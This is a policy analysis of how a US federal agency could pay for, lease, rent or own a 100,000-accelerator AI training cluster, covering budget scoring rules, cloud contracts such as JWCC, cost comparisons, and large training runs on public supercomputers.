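Congress avoided a repeat at the start of fiscal 2027 by passing a stopgap that became law on 2 September and expires on 11 December. The Senate passed it by 90 votes to 6 in early August and the House by 370 to 48 when it returned from recess, according to Harvard University's *Congress Extends Government Funding Through December 11* (2026). According to the Peter G. Peterson Foundation's *What Is a Continuing Resolution?*, none of the 12 regular bills had passed by 2 September.

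A stopgap spending bill at last year's rate gives nothing to the new Office of Artificial Intelligence and Quantum, which had no 2026 appropriation. Wilkinson reports that both chambers also refused the office's $1.2 billion request for 2027. In November the Senate Appropriations Committee proposed up to about $467.8 million for Genesis work in three other offices. House appropriators supported the mission but wanted more detail on its costs and infrastructure needs, according to the American Geophysical Union (AGU, 2026). Their request is reasonable because the department has published little about its deals for Lux, Equinox and Solstice.

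### Would a lease spread the cost?

A company that can't or won't pay $5 billion at once can rent the hardware and pay each year. A federal agency can do the same, but how the budget counts the payments depends on the lease. The scoring rules, which Congress and the White House agreed on in connection with the Budget Enforcement Act of 1990, treat a lease that amounts to a purchase much like a purchase, so an agency gains little by calling the payments rent.

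The current tests are in OMB's *Appendix B—Budgetary Treatment of Lease-Purchases and Leases of Capital Assets* (2025), part of its budget manual, Circular A-11. An operating lease, the class with the lightest treatment, must meet all six of these conditions:

1. The lessor owns the asset during the lease, and ownership does not pass to the government at the end or shortly after.
2. The government has no option to buy the asset for less than its market value.
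3. The lease lasts no more than 75% of the asset's economic life.
4. The present value of the minimum payments is no more than 90% of the asset's market value at the start.
5. The asset is general-purpose, and the lessor does not build it to the government's unique specification.
6. A private market for the asset exists.

A lease that transfers ownership is a lease-purchase. Any other lease that fails one of the tests for an operating lease is a capital lease. In both cases, the agency needs budget authority for the present value of the payments before it signs.

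Present value is what future payments are worth today, given the interest that money could earn in the meantime. OMB calculates it using the Treasury's borrowing rate for a similar term. Suppose a lessor buys the reference hardware for $5 billion and charges $1.3 billion in rent at the end of each year, and the rate is 4%. The first payment is worth $1.3 billion divided by 1.04, or $1.25 billion. The next three are worth $1.20 billion, $1.16 billion and $1.11 billion.

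| | Three-year lease | Four-year lease | Three years with two one-year renewals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of five-year life (limit 75%) | 60% | 80% | 100% |
| Total rent | $3.9 billion | $5.2 billion | $6.5 billion |
| Present value of rent | $3.61 billion | $4.72 billion | $5.79 billion |
| Share of hardware price (limit 90%) | 72% | 94% | 116% |
| Result on the two numerical tests | passes both | fails both | fails both |

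An agency cannot use renewals to get around the limits, because when OMB calculates the lease term, it assumes the agency will use any renewal option that needs no new law. It also ignores cancellation clauses. Renting for five years would cost $790 million more in present value than buying the hardware, because this lessor earns a return of about 9.4% while the Treasury borrows at 4%.

The three-year result depends on the assumed economic life of the chips. If Michael Burry is right that it is only two or three years, the longest lease allowed is at most 27 months. If it is four years, a three-year lease is exactly at the limit and still passes. OMB must approve the assumptions, so an agency can't choose whatever life is convenient.

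A three-year lease also leaves the lessor with most of the risk that the chips lose value quickly. The lessor would receive $3.9 billion in lease payments on hardware that cost $5 billion. To earn even 4% a year, it would have to sell the used chips for about $1.57 billion, or 31% of their original price. A lessor that doubted it could get that price would charge more, and the 90% test would allow payments of up to about $1.62 billion a year.

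### The other lease tests

Standard GPU racks should meet the remaining conditions more easily than Frontier or El Capitan would have. Many companies buy and rent them, and the lessor could move them to another customer. If the agency wanted special features, such as equipment for classified work, it should normally pay for those separately at the start, because otherwise the asset might no longer count as general-purpose.

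The location is a bigger problem because the national laboratories are on government land. OMB presumes that a project on such land serves a special purpose of the government, which would make the reference lease a capital lease even with a three-year term. To avoid that classification, the agency would have to persuade OMB to set the presumption aside or put the cluster in a commercial data center. Using a commercial data center would give up the main practical advantage of a laboratory, its existing site and staff.

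The rules could also affect Argonne's search for at least $6 billion in private money for a 100,000-GPU center. If the government leases capacity back from a public-private partnership, OMB treats the deal as a capital lease at best. It does so only if private partners own most of the partnership and contribute at least 20% of the value of its assets, and the government does not guarantee the rent. Otherwise OMB counts the partnership as part of the government. OMB also tells agencies not to use partnerships mainly to obtain private financing. An agreement that gives the government a share of the computing hours without committing it to pay rent would raise different questions, but agencies must still show OMB any financing proposal for a project on government land.

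Even an operating lease needs a large appropriation at the start. The agency must set aside the rent for the full term, unless it can cancel, in which case it may set aside the first year's rent plus the cost of canceling. Without a cancellation clause, the three-year lease would need $3.9 billion at signing. That is more than the $3.61 billion needed up front for a capital lease on the same terms, because the agency charges a capital lease's interest to later budgets. With a cancellation fee of six months' rent, the operating lease would need $1.95 billion in the first year. Almost all of the budget advantage therefore depends on a low cancellation fee. A lessor might accept one while customers are waiting for GPUs, but it would want more if it expected the shortage to end.

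The Energy Department's laboratories have leased supercomputers before. In the 2010s, the department's budget requests for the Oak Ridge and Argonne computing centers included lease payments that spread the cost of a machine over several years. Each of those machines cost less than a twentieth as much as the reference purchase. A lease that ended with the laboratory owning the machine would count as a lease-purchase under Appendix B. OMB now wants to review any lease with total payments above $50 million while the agency is still developing the idea, so a laboratory could not arrange a $3.9 billion lease within its operating budget without OMB's knowledge.

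### $5 billion beside other budgets

The Department of Energy reports that its main civilian computing program received $1,116 million in fiscal 2026, including $513 million for the centers that run Frontier and Aurora. The reference hardware would cost about four and a half times the program's annual budget, and even the rent of $1.3 billion a year would exceed that budget. The National Nuclear Security Administration, for which the White House requested $32.8 billion in 2027, could fit the purchase into its budget much more easily, but its computers serve the weapons program first.

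The cost also falls almost entirely in one year because of the full-funding rule. Appropriators divide a fixed total among many programs, and the Energy Department shares a bill with the Army Corps of Engineers and western water projects. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Energy and Water Development*, House appropriators proposed to raise that bill by $768 million in 2027. The cluster would cost more than six times that increase, so Congress would have to make large cuts elsewhere or raise the total.

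Large technology companies spend such sums routinely. In 2025, capital spending was about $130 billion at Amazon, $91 billion at Alphabet and $72 billion at Meta. Amazon spent the price of the reference hardware every two weeks, and Meta every 25 days. All three planned to spend far more in 2026. The federal government has more money than any of them, but the law already commits most of that money to specific purposes, and no agency head can redirect $5 billion that quickly.

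Berg and Ho estimate that a government spending on the scale of its largest past projects could carry out a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ calculations by the end of 2027, given the money and chips they assume. That is around 500 times as large as the largest run known when they wrote in July 2025, and 10,000 times as large as the run for GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model.

This estimate comes from two methods. The first assumes Apollo-level spending of $244 billion a year for three years, with 80% going to hardware whose performance per dollar improves by 30% a year. If the chips train for 100 days in 8-bit arithmetic at 40% of their rated speed, they complete 1.2 × 10²⁹ calculations. The second uses projected Nvidia sales in the US and gives the 27 million H100-equivalents, enough for about 3 × 10²⁹ calculations. Spending at the Manhattan Project's level is half as high and would buy about 0.6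 × 10²⁹ calculations by the first method.

Pooling companies' existing chips, as the estimate assumes, would by itself give the project four to five times the computing of the largest private effort. Berg and Ho estimate that new power generation would cost only about $8 billion and suggest using the Defense Production Act to get it quickly. They acknowledge that extra demand could raise chip prices, that a war over Taiwan could cut supply, and that developers need time for trial runs before a very large training run.

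The federal budget would limit such a project more than the estimate allows for. Manhattan-level spending is two and a half times the Energy Department's entire $49.1 billion appropriation for 2026, and Apollo-level spending is five times that appropriation. Even if the White House added the project to the fiscal 2028 budget at the last minute, regular appropriations would arrive in October 2027 at the earliest, three months before the date in the estimate. A project on that scale would need a special law. Companies have shown that spending on this scale is possible. The combined 2025 capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet and Meta exceeded the Apollo figure, though not all of it went to AI.

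### Ways around the ordinary cycle

Congress can move much faster by designating money as emergency spending, which exempts it from the usual budget limits. The coronavirus relief law of March 2020 passed within weeks of the national emergency and included $99.5 million for access to the Energy Department's research facilities. Livermore used money from the law to buy a computer cluster. A $5 billion request would need a much stronger case, such as a rival state's sudden advance or an attack on private data centers, and most senators would have to agree.

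Reconciliation is a budget procedure that lets the Senate pass tax and spending changes by a simple majority. The July 2025 reconciliation law gave the Department of Energy $150 million for AI models. Five months later, the department announced more than $320 million in AI awards, funded partly by that law and partly by regular appropriations, according to insideHPC's *DOE Awards $320M for Genesis Mission, AI for Science* (2025). The awards included $30 million for Argonne to lead a consortium on scientific AI models and $40 million for the American Science Cloud, a shared computing and data platform (Zhang, *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape*, 2025).

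Five months from law to awards is much faster than two years. The money also does not depend on the next spending bill, so a stopgap does not freeze it. But reconciliation works only when one party controls both chambers and the White House and can agree on a large package. Reaching that agreement can take most of a year. The AI money in the 2025 law would buy about 3,000 accelerators at the reference price. Reconciliation could provide a much larger sum, but no Congress has yet used it to buy a training cluster.

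An agency might also sign a contract now and pay for it later. Congress can pass an advance appropriation, which provides money for a future year, or give the agency contract authority, which lets it sign before the cash is available. Both require a law and count in the budget. Making an appropriation conditional does not avoid this. Under OMB's *Appendix A—Scorekeeping Guidelines* (2025), an appropriation that depends on a later decision by the executive branch counts as new budget authority when Congress passes it.

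Options are more practical. An agency could buy 25,000 accelerators and take an option on 75,000 more without committing to buy them. Later phases would then take less time because the price and terms would already be set. However, a chip maker that has sold its whole year's output has little reason to hold 75,000 accelerators for a customer that may never get the money. It would either charge for the reservation or offer a price without a delivery date.

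Private partners can supply some capacity in the meantime. Wilkinson reports that companies have committed $2.5 billion to the Genesis Mission in computing, access to models, tokens (the units in which companies sell model use) and other support. The total is half the price of the reference hardware, but it comes in many forms from many companies and can't be combined into one training cluster.

### Shifting money, and the argument over Genesis

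Reprogramming means moving money between programs within the same appropriation. An agency can do it in weeks because it needs no new law. The Energy Department's spending laws have long required 30 days' notice to the appropriations committees for larger shifts, and have barred the department from using reprogramming to start a new program. Congress has more freedom. Its 2026 spending law moved unspent 2021 infrastructure money to nuclear projects. *Congress Cuts Dept of Energy Dollars, Shifts IIJA Funding*, from Taxpayers for Common Sense, criticized the move as a way around sound budgeting.

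Some lawmakers believe the Energy Department has already exceeded its powers. In February 2026 Senator Patty Murray and Representative Marcy Kaptur, both senior Democratic appropriators, asked GAO to examine a shift of money from other clean-energy programs to geothermal energy (Picon (2026), in *Dems request probe of DOE geothermal funding announcement*). GAO reported in June that the department's 2025 spending plan did not match what Congress had approved for wind, solar, water and geothermal programs, and that any spending above the approved amounts would be illegal. Energy Secretary Chris Wright told a House hearing that the matter was with OMB. The White House may not accept GAO's reading, since OMB (2025) had revised Circular A-11 to describe GAO's opinions as non-binding on the executive branch.

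That case did not involve AI, but at the same hearing Representative Bill Foster accused the department of imposing a "Genesis tax" on its other research. Wright replied that Genesis does not take money from the Office of Science's programs, because its AI tools can be used across all scientific fields (Zhang (2026), in *Energy Secretary Takes Heat in First House Science Hearing*). He defended a proposed 54% cut to biological and environmental research as moving money to where it would do the most good, and cited better hurricane tracking as one thing Genesis could provide.

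Wright's reply does not fully answer Foster. An AI tool may help a climate scientist, but it does not replace money for instruments and staff. The House Science Committee's *An Overview of the Department of Energy’s Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026) describes the new AI office's $1.2 billion as a reallocation from the Office of Science, whose request was $1.11 billion below its 2026 budget. Formally, the new office's money was to come from old hydrogen funds, so this was not a simple transfer between the two offices. But the department's request partly attributes cuts of 22% in applied mathematics and 41% in computer science to the "transition of some efforts to the Department-wide AI initiative". Increases for other computing research would have offset most of these two cuts.

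The proposed cuts are also separate from claims about money that Congress had already approved. By November there were reports that Gil's office was diverting research funds to Genesis, which he disputed in an interview with Zhang (2026), *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*. The 2027 request is good evidence of what the administration wanted, but it doesn't show what happened to the 2026 money.

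Appropriators did not accept the proposed trade. The House bill left the AI office unfunded and gave the Office of Science $8.53 billion, $1.39 billion more than the White House had requested. Gil told Wilkinson that the mission was "limited by funding". If the department spent all of the Senate's $467.8 million on hardware at the reference price, it would get about 9,400 accelerators.

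## Renting capacity instead of owning it

A federal agency can also rent computing time on company-owned machines. The government already rents computers for weather forecasting and military software, and companies donate computing to researchers. None of these arrangements puts anywhere near 100,000 accelerators on one job. At an assumed price of $3 per accelerator-hour, renting the reference cluster would cost less than owning it if the government used it less than about 65% of the time over five years. The 65% figure depends heavily on how rents change, and it matters only if some company has 100,000 accelerators to spare.

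### Weather forecasts on a contractor's machines

The National Weather Service, part of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), runs its forecast models on two identical supercomputers, Dogwood in Virginia and Cactus in Arizona. General Dynamics Information Technology (GDIT) provides and operates the machines and the buildings that house them.

The Weather Service once relied on a single large Cray in a government data center, according to Michaud's *Past, Present, and Future of HPC* (2025). When the Cray failed, two smaller machines ran the models at lower resolution. An electrical fire broke out in the Cray in September 1999, and the Weather Service then switched to a pair of equal machines. It later moved to a pair in a building that IBM owned, where it began to deliver more than 99% of its forecast products on time. The National Weather Service (2007) recorded 99.48%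 of products on time in 2006, and 99.86% availability. Having an equal backup machine probably improved reliability as much as moving to IBM's building did.

NOAA chose General Dynamics Information Technology (GDIT) from two bidders in February 2020. The contract is worth up to $505 million over ten years, and General Dynamics (2020) described it as supercomputing "as-a-service". NOAA (2022) gave the term as eight years with a two-year renewal, but Edwards (2020) reported five years, three option years and a two-year transition, which would have let the agency leave much sooner. According to GDIT, the order to build the two supercomputers had a fixed price of $150 million.

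Under the minimums Michaud lists, the Weather Service must be able to use the system for forecasting 99.9% of the time, which allows less than nine hours of interruption a year, and 99% of products must be on time. The previous contract, with IBM, had the same minimums and penalties for missing them. *Supercomputing at the United States National Weather Service (NWS)* (Cosgrove, 2018) reported that the defined penalties had "worked well".

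The system sometimes fails despite these requirements. On 6 May 2026, a hardware fault interrupted several forecast models. Staff reran them and expected only minor delays (Kempisty, 2026, *Production Model Delays*).

A contract for a training cluster could not reuse these terms unchanged. NOAA gets much of its reliability from a complete second machine about 3,500 kilometers away, which developers use while the first one produces forecasts. Few buyers would pay for a spare cluster of 100,000 accelerators. A large job can also fail while the machine as a whole counts as available, as at Frontier. A rental contract for training would work better if it tied payment to the amount of training completed.

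Renting was not especially quick either. GDIT's machines took over the forecasts in June 2022, 28 months after the award. NOAA had consulted industry by September 2018, so the process took at least 45 months. That is a long time for two machines that now run at 14.5 petaflops each, about a hundredth of Frontier's speed.

According to HigherGov's *WCOSS3* (2025), the Commerce Department expected in March 2025 to award a successor contract worth up to $100 million late that year. Executive Gov reported that Google has said its cloud machines will be the "primary computing backbone" for NOAA's workloads. The Weather Service was still using the Dogwood and Cactus supercomputers at the time of that report.

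### JEDI and the contract that replaced it

The Pentagon took more than five years to get a department-wide contract for rented computing. The Congressional Research Service's *Amazon Protest of the Department of Defense's JEDI Cloud Contract Award* (2019) traces the effort to a September 2017 memo from the deputy defense secretary. The resulting contract, the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure (JEDI), would have paid a single company up to $10 billion over ten years. The dates up to April 2021 come from Euronews (2021).

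| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 2018 | The Pentagon requests bids and plans an award for September |
| August 2018 | Oracle protests the choice of a single winner |
| October 2018 | Google withdraws |
| November 2018 | GAO rejects Oracle's protest |
| October 2019 | Microsoft wins |
| November 2019 | Amazon contests the award, alleging political interference |
| September 2020 | The Pentagon re-evaluates the bids and again prefers Microsoft |
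| April 2021 | A judge refuses to dismiss Amazon's claims of interference |
| July 2021 | The Pentagon cancels JEDI |
| December 2022 | Four companies win the replacement contract |

The Department of Defense's *Future of the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure Cloud Contract* gives changes in needs and technology as the official reason for the cancellation. CSIS's *The Pentagon Issues Order 66 to Terminate JEDI* emphasizes the prospect of further delay after the April ruling. Both explanations can be true, since the specification was three years old when the contract was cancelled and the lawsuits had taken much of that time.

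The replacement, the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability (JWCC), went to Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, which compete for individual orders under a shared ceiling of $9 billion. Dividing the work removed the main reason to sue. The contract text from the Department of Defense (2024) sets a three-year base period and two one-year options, which only the government can decide to use. The second option starts on 28 November 2026.

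Orders began slowly. Defense News (2023) reported 13 orders worth over $200 million in August 2023. A year later the total was close to $1 billion, according to AFCEA's *The Military’s Cloud Sees Almost $1 Billion in Task Orders*. Perez reported for MeriTalk that it had passed $3.9 billion by the end of fiscal year 2025. A defense official told MeriTalk that the military buys much more cloud computing outside the contract.

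By mid-2026 the Pentagon had placed more than 200 cloud orders, which took an average of 45 business days to award, according to AFCEA's *Lofty Goals for the Next Version of the Military Cloud* (2026). That is much faster than most routes for buying a cluster, but the average order was worth roughly $20 million. Reserving 100,000 accelerators for six months at $3 an hour each would cost $1.3 billion, and the whole order would have to go to one company because a training run cannot be split among four competing clouds. The losing companies would have good reason to protest, so the award could easily take longer than 45 business days.

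Renting the reference cluster would also use up much of the contract. At most $5.1 billion of the ceiling was left after fiscal 2025, enough for just under two years. Edwards (2026), in *DISA Seeks Offers for $21.6B JWCC UCM Core Cloud IDIQ*, reported that the Pentagon asked in September for offers on the planned successor, a ten-year contract open to US hyperscalers with a ceiling of $21.6 billion. Renting the cluster for five years would use about 60% of that. The ceiling only limits orders, however, and the Pentagon would still need money from Congress for each one.

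### Donated computing

Some researchers get free computing time through the pilot of the National AI Research Resource, which the National Science Foundation (NSF) launched in January 2024 to connect them with computers, data and models that agencies and companies contribute. Government Executive (2026) reports that the pilot was due to end in January 2026 but is becoming a permanent program. According to NSF, it has supported more than 800 projects and has over 25 private partners. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) explains that the San Diego Supercomputer Center leads a new operations center for it with the Texas Advanced Computing Center.

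The contributions are small compared with the capacity of a training cluster. NSF announced that the cloud company Voltage Park had pledged one million GPU-hours on Nvidia H100s, enough to keep 114 GPUs busy for a year or 100,000 GPUs busy for ten hours. Amazon offered cloud credits for at least 20 projects. Contributions of this size suit a program that serves hundreds of separate teams, most of which need far less computing than a frontier training run.

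Companies have pledged much more to the Genesis Mission. In October 2026 the White House announced that 11 companies would contribute $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits. *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that Nvidia pledged $1 billion, AMD $500 million and OpenAI $200 million. At $3 an hour, the full $2.4 billion would pay for 11 months of computing on the reference cluster. But not all of it is for computing, and a credit valued at list price can cost the donor far less than its face value.

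Microsoft has given more detail about its smaller pledge of July 2026. Burt reports that $40 million of the $60 million is for cloud computing and AI credits over three years, and the rest is for engineering and support. At $3 an hour, the $40 million would run the reference cluster for five and a half days.

Donated computing credits save public money and need no appropriation, but the donor decides how much to give and which services the credits can buy. An agency could not plan a long training run around them unless the donor guaranteed the hardware and the dates.

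### Amazon's plan for federal customers

In November 2025 Amazon announced that it would invest up to $50 billion in AI and supercomputing for US government customers. The investment would add nearly 1.3 gigawatts of capacity to Amazon's cloud regions for top-secret, secret and sensitive unclassified work. That capacity is more than six times the power of the reference cluster and slightly more than Colossus 2's IT power in November 2026. The cost would be about $38 million per megawatt, similar to the estimates for private sites.

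Amazon said it would break ground in 2026. MeriTalk noted that the company named no locations and gave no detailed construction schedule, so progress at the end of that year is hard to judge. Amazon's site in New Carlisle took an estimated 16 months from land clearing to first operation. At that pace, work that began in mid-2026 would produce usable computing in late 2027, though secure buildings may take longer.

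If Amazon goes ahead, agencies could rent classified AI computing without first paying for a data center. Amazon would bear the cost of any capacity agencies did not use, and would presumably set its prices to cover that risk. The words "up to" also allow Amazon to build less if federal orders are lower than expected.

### What the reference cluster would cost to own and to rent

Older government studies favored ownership. In 2011, the Energy Department's Magellan project found that the department's own computing centers were typically three to seven times cheaper than commercial clouds. A 2018 NASA study reached a similar conclusion about the agency's main supercomputers. Both compared heavily used CPU-based machines with the clouds of the time, so they are of limited use for pricing GPUs in 2026. But heavy use can still more than cancel the savings from renting, as CSIS notes.

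The comparison below uses the reference purchase of 100,000 accelerators over five years. The owner's costs include only a third of the $3.5 billion for the building, cooling and power supply, which are assumed to last 15 years. Electricity for a 270-megawatt site is priced at $1 million per megawatt per year, the Energy Department's usual figure. Staff, spare parts and repairs are assumed to cost $200 million a year.

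| Cost of owning for five years | |
|---|---|
| Hardware | $5.0 billion |
| Share of building, cooling and power supply | $1.2 billion |
| Electricity | $1.35 billion |
| Staff, spare parts and repairs | $1.0 billion |
| Total | $8.5 billion |

Epoch AI's cost model for a 1-gigawatt site gives the same total when scaled down to 200 megawatts, if the 1 gigawatt refers to IT power.

The rent of $3 per accelerator-hour is also an assumption, since cloud companies negotiate orders of this size in private. If customers rented the machine 85% of the time, a private owner with the same costs would need to charge about that much to earn the 9.4% return used in the earlier lease example. Prices may be higher in a shortage. Anthropic's payments to SpaceX of $1.25 billion a month would come to about $7.40 per GPU-hour if they covered only Colossus 1, but they also cover some of Colossus 2, so the true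 rate is lower.

| Use over five years | Accelerator-hours used | Cost if owned | Owner's cost per hour used | Cost if rented at $3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.31 billion | $8.5 billion | $6.48 | $3.9 billion |
| 60% | 2.63 billion | $8.5 billion | $3.24 | $7.9 billion |
| 90% | 3.94 billion | $8.5 billion | $2.16 | $11.8 billion |

An owner pays nearly the same whether the machine is busy or idle, apart from some savings on electricity. Renting costs $4.6 billion less than owning at 30% use and $3.3 billion more at 90%. The two cost the same at 65% use, but that break-even point changes greatly under other reasonable assumptions.

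| Change to the assumptions | Break-even use |
|---|---|
| None | 65% |
| Rent of $4 an hour | 49% |
| Rent of $2 an hour | 97% |
| Future payments discounted at 4% a year | 74% |
| Building has no further use after five years | 83% |
| Chips last only three years, at the same rent | 90% |
| Rent for the same computing falls as chips improve by 30% a year | over 100% |

The last row, which uses Berg and Ho's rate of improvement, matters most. If rents kept pace with that rate, the average price over five years for the same amount of computing would be about $1.90, and renting would be slightly cheaper than owning, even for a machine in constant use. But rents follow falling costs only when suppliers have to compete for customers. While chip makers are selling everything they can produce, a renter might pay as much in the third year as in the first, or more.

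All these figures assume that the government pays only for the hours it uses, but a company would be unlikely to keep 100,000 accelerators available on those terms. An agency that reserved the whole cluster for five years would pay $13.1 billion no matter how much it used the machine, $4.6 billion more than an owner would pay.

The pattern of use therefore matters as much as the average. An agency that always needs 30,000 accelerators could buy a cluster of that size for about $2.6 billion, if costs fell in proportion to size, while renting them would cost $3.9 billion. Renting makes more sense for an agency that needs all 100,000 for 18 months and then none, because the company can rent the accelerators to someone else afterwards.

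### Speed, upgrades and control

Renting makes the most sense for a government that wants to train one large model as soon as possible. If a suitable cluster already exists, the agency can skip construction and most of the wait for an appropriation large enough to buy one. Renting for six months would cost $1.3 billion, compared with $8.5 billion to buy, and the government would not be left with an aging machine if the project failed. This only works for a short rental, because a long reservation of a cluster built for one agency might count as a capital lease.

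Renting can also bring newer hardware, but NOAA's record on this is mixed. GDIT expanded Dogwood and Cactus by 20% in August 2023, just over a year after they opened (Bennet, 2023, *NOAA, GDIT Boost Weather & Climate Supercomputer Capacity*). Under the earlier IBM contract, upgrades added new machines beside old ones until the system combined equipment from IBM, Cray and Dell. Cosgrove reported that some of the original parts "got too old", and IBM sold their product line midway through the contract.

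That NOAA contract required computing capacity to grow at a fixed price. Cosgrove wanted the next one to tie the increase to an industry index, since NOAA's budget was fixed but hardware costs would change. An AI rental contract could similarly guarantee a set amount of training each year and let the supplier choose the chips. When rack prices are rising, the supplier would want to be paid for taking on that risk.

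Classified work limits which rented capacity an agency can use. JWCC covers everything up to top secret, and most of its workload is at the two levels for sensitive unclassified and secret information, which require separate, approved data centers. An agency that wanted to train a secret model could not use idle GPUs in an ordinary commercial region. The supplier would need enough accelerators in its secret region, all on one fast network, which Amazon's plan could eventually provide. An agency that owned its site would also have to secure the building and clear the staff, but it could design the whole site for one purpose.

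During a shortage, a renter has only the priority its contract gives it. The Defense Production Act covers services as well as goods, so an agency could try to put its order for computing time ahead of other customers' orders. Enforcing that might mean stopping another company's training run, which would cause far more conflict than delaying its chip delivery. An owner has to secure its chips only once, and can then run its most important job first.

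The case for owning is strongest when a program is permanent and interrupting it would seriously harm the country. Suppliers can decline government work, as Google did in 2018 when it withdrew from JEDI, partly because of its new ethical guidelines. Google later joined JWCC, so a refusal may not be permanent. But a supplier that cut off service during a training run would stop the run immediately, and might hold the only copies of the checkpoints. A good contract would require notice and let the agency keep copies elsewhere, but damages for a breach would not make up for the lost months. An agency that owns its computers also depends on vendors for repairs and software, though it could usually keep training for some time without them.

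Congress can also end a rental by not funding the next order. On the figures above, an agency would need $470 million a year to keep the cluster running if it already owned it, but $2.6 billion a year to rent it full-time.

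## Training large models on public machines

An agency that owns its cluster still has to keep one training job running for weeks or months. Public supercomputer centers have little practice at this, because they normally run many shorter jobs for many users. The best-documented success is Apertus, a model with 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). A public center in Lugano, Switzerland, trained it in 2025 on up to 4,096 GPUs over about three months. The runs that US laboratories have described on Frontier and Aurora are far smaller.

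### Speed tests on Frontier

Dash, Lyngaas and colleagues (2023), in *Optimizing Distributed Training on Frontier for Large Language Models*, tested models of 22 billion, 175 billion and 1 trillion parameters. The largest needs at least 14 terabytes of memory. Each Frontier accelerator works as two GPUs with 64 gigabytes each, so the team spread each copy of that model over 512 GPUs. They split individual layers across the eight GPUs in a node, where connections are fastest, and put successive groups of layers on different nodes. Several copies then trained in parallel on different text.

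The standard training software was written for Nvidia GPUs, so the team converted the code to run on AMD's chips and worked with AMD's developers to replace missing libraries. The three models reached 38%, 36% and 32% of the chips' peak 16-bit speed, and the largest model was the slowest. Speed per chip held steady in tests on up to 3,072 half-accelerators, about 4% of the machine.

These were only speed tests. The trillion-parameter model ran for ten steps, and the team did not finish training any of the three models. Dash and colleagues calculate that training the largest on 20 trillion tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads) would require 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations. At the measured speed, that would take 20 years on the part of Frontier they used, or ten months on all of it.

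Even ten months is optimistic. The GPUs ran much faster when each processed at least one text sample per step, but on the full machine that would require batches of about 150 million tokens. The largest batch the team knew of for an open model was 16 million tokens, and training can become unstable when batches are too large.

### AuroraGPT and Intel's models on Aurora

Argonne's language-model project, AuroraGPT, has not yet produced a model as large as first proposed. TechRadar's *The GPT to rule them all* described a planned science model with one trillion parameters. By June 2026, the main completed model had 2 billion parameters, and the team was training one with 20 billion. Argonne National Laboratory (2025) said it paid for the project from its internal research funds.

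*Production Pre-Training at Scale* (Foreman, Nichols and colleagues, 2026) reports that the smaller model trained on 7.77 trillion tokens using 1,536 GPUs, 2.4% of Aurora. A common rule of thumb, six calculations per parameter per token, puts the total at about 9 × 10²² calculations. A log entry from a later run shows 3,919 tokens a second, apparently for each half of a GPU. If so, each half would be running at about 47 teraflops, a fifth of its peak, since *AERIS* (2025) gives the peak for a whole GPU as 458 teraflops in 16-bit arithmetic. At that speed, training on the 7.77 trillion tokens would take seven and a half days without interruptions.

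Faulty nodes killed at least five of the team's jobs in two weeks. Some jobs crashed, but others hung silently, holding hundreds of nodes while no training took place. The team now requests about 2% more nodes than it needs and uses software that swaps in a spare after a failure. On 23 May 2026, a job stopped making progress at step 37. The software waited 30 minutes, killed the job, replaced a node and restarted it within seconds.

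One fault let the training continue but kept part of the model from learning. In one version, the software kept its main copy of the parameters in 16-bit precision, and rounding erased every update to 25 groups of them. The training error looked reasonable for more than 17,000 steps, while the model's score on a science test stayed at the level of guessing. The team needed regular tests of what the model had learned, because more reliable hardware would not have prevented this fault.

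Intel has also trained models on Aurora. The main example in *Scalable Pretraining of Large Mixture of Experts Language Models on Aurora* (Vooturi, Kalamkar and colleagues, 2026) is a model with 7 billion parameters, of which it uses only 1.3 billion for each token. Intel trained it on 4 trillion tokens with 1,536 GPUs. As a demonstration, Intel also trained a 220-billion-parameter model on only 100 billion tokens. In scaling tests, the larger model ran on up to 6,144 GPUs, about a tenth of Aurora, with around 90% of the efficiency it had on 192 GPUs.

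### Apertus on Alps

Alps, a supercomputer at the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS), has 10,752 Nvidia GH200 chips. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Apertus* that training their 70-billion-parameter model there on 15 trillion tokens took 6.74 × 10²⁴ floating-point operations. With 4,096 GPUs running, each processed 723 tokens a second. That works out to 325 teraflops per GPU, about a third of the chip's rated 16-bit speed of roughly 990 teraflops.

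| | Frontier test | AuroraGPT | Intel on Aurora | Apertus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 1 trillion | 2 billion | 7 billion | 70 billion |
| Tokens | ten steps only | 7.77 trillion | 4 trillion | 15 trillion |
| Accelerators | up to 1,536 | 1,536 | 1,536 | 2,048–4,096 |
| Share of peak speed | 32% | about 20% (estimate, later run) | — | about 33% (estimate) |
| Interruptions | — | at least five jobs lost in two weeks, across the project | — | every few hours |
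| Duration | — | — | — | about 3 months |
| Total calculations | — | 9 × 10²² | 3 × 10²² | 6.7 × 10²⁴ |

At full speed, 4,096 GPUs would have finished in 59 days. Hernández-Cano and colleagues think 90 days is realistic with overheads, which implies the machine would do useful training about two-thirds of the time.

*An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli et al., 2026) describes what delayed the work. A bug in the Linux kernel kept crashing nodes. The kernel's developers had published a fix in 2022, but the newest version that CSCS had validated for Alps did not include it. Delayed control messages slowed the network on large jobs. Other users' work slowed the shared storage, until the engineers moved the training data to faster flash drives. A storm also interrupted the cooling system, which uses lake water.

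CSCS engineers worked through these problems with Nvidia, HPE and the researchers. Preparations began in 2024, and training of the main model and a smaller one lasted from March to early August 2025. The center's first attempt at this scale succeeded, but it needed far more support than an ordinary scientific project gets.

No training run on public machines in 2026 has clearly surpassed Apertus in computation. CSCS released Apertus 1.5 in July as an update rather than an entirely new model (CSCS, 2026). OpenEuroLLM, a European project that uses several public supercomputers, has worked on a 32-billion-parameter model, which would need about 35 trillion training tokens to match the computation of Apertus.

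### Who gets the machine, and for how long

The Energy Department gives out much of the time on its largest computers through yearly competitions. Scientists propose projects, and the winners get a budget of node-hours and submit jobs to a shared queue. Such machines typically limit jobs to 12 or 24 hours. *Application Failures and Machine Computational Efficiency* (Graziani, Lusch and Messer, 2026) covers the 331,640 multi-node jobs, about 900 a day, that projects from the two main competitions ran on Frontier in 2024.

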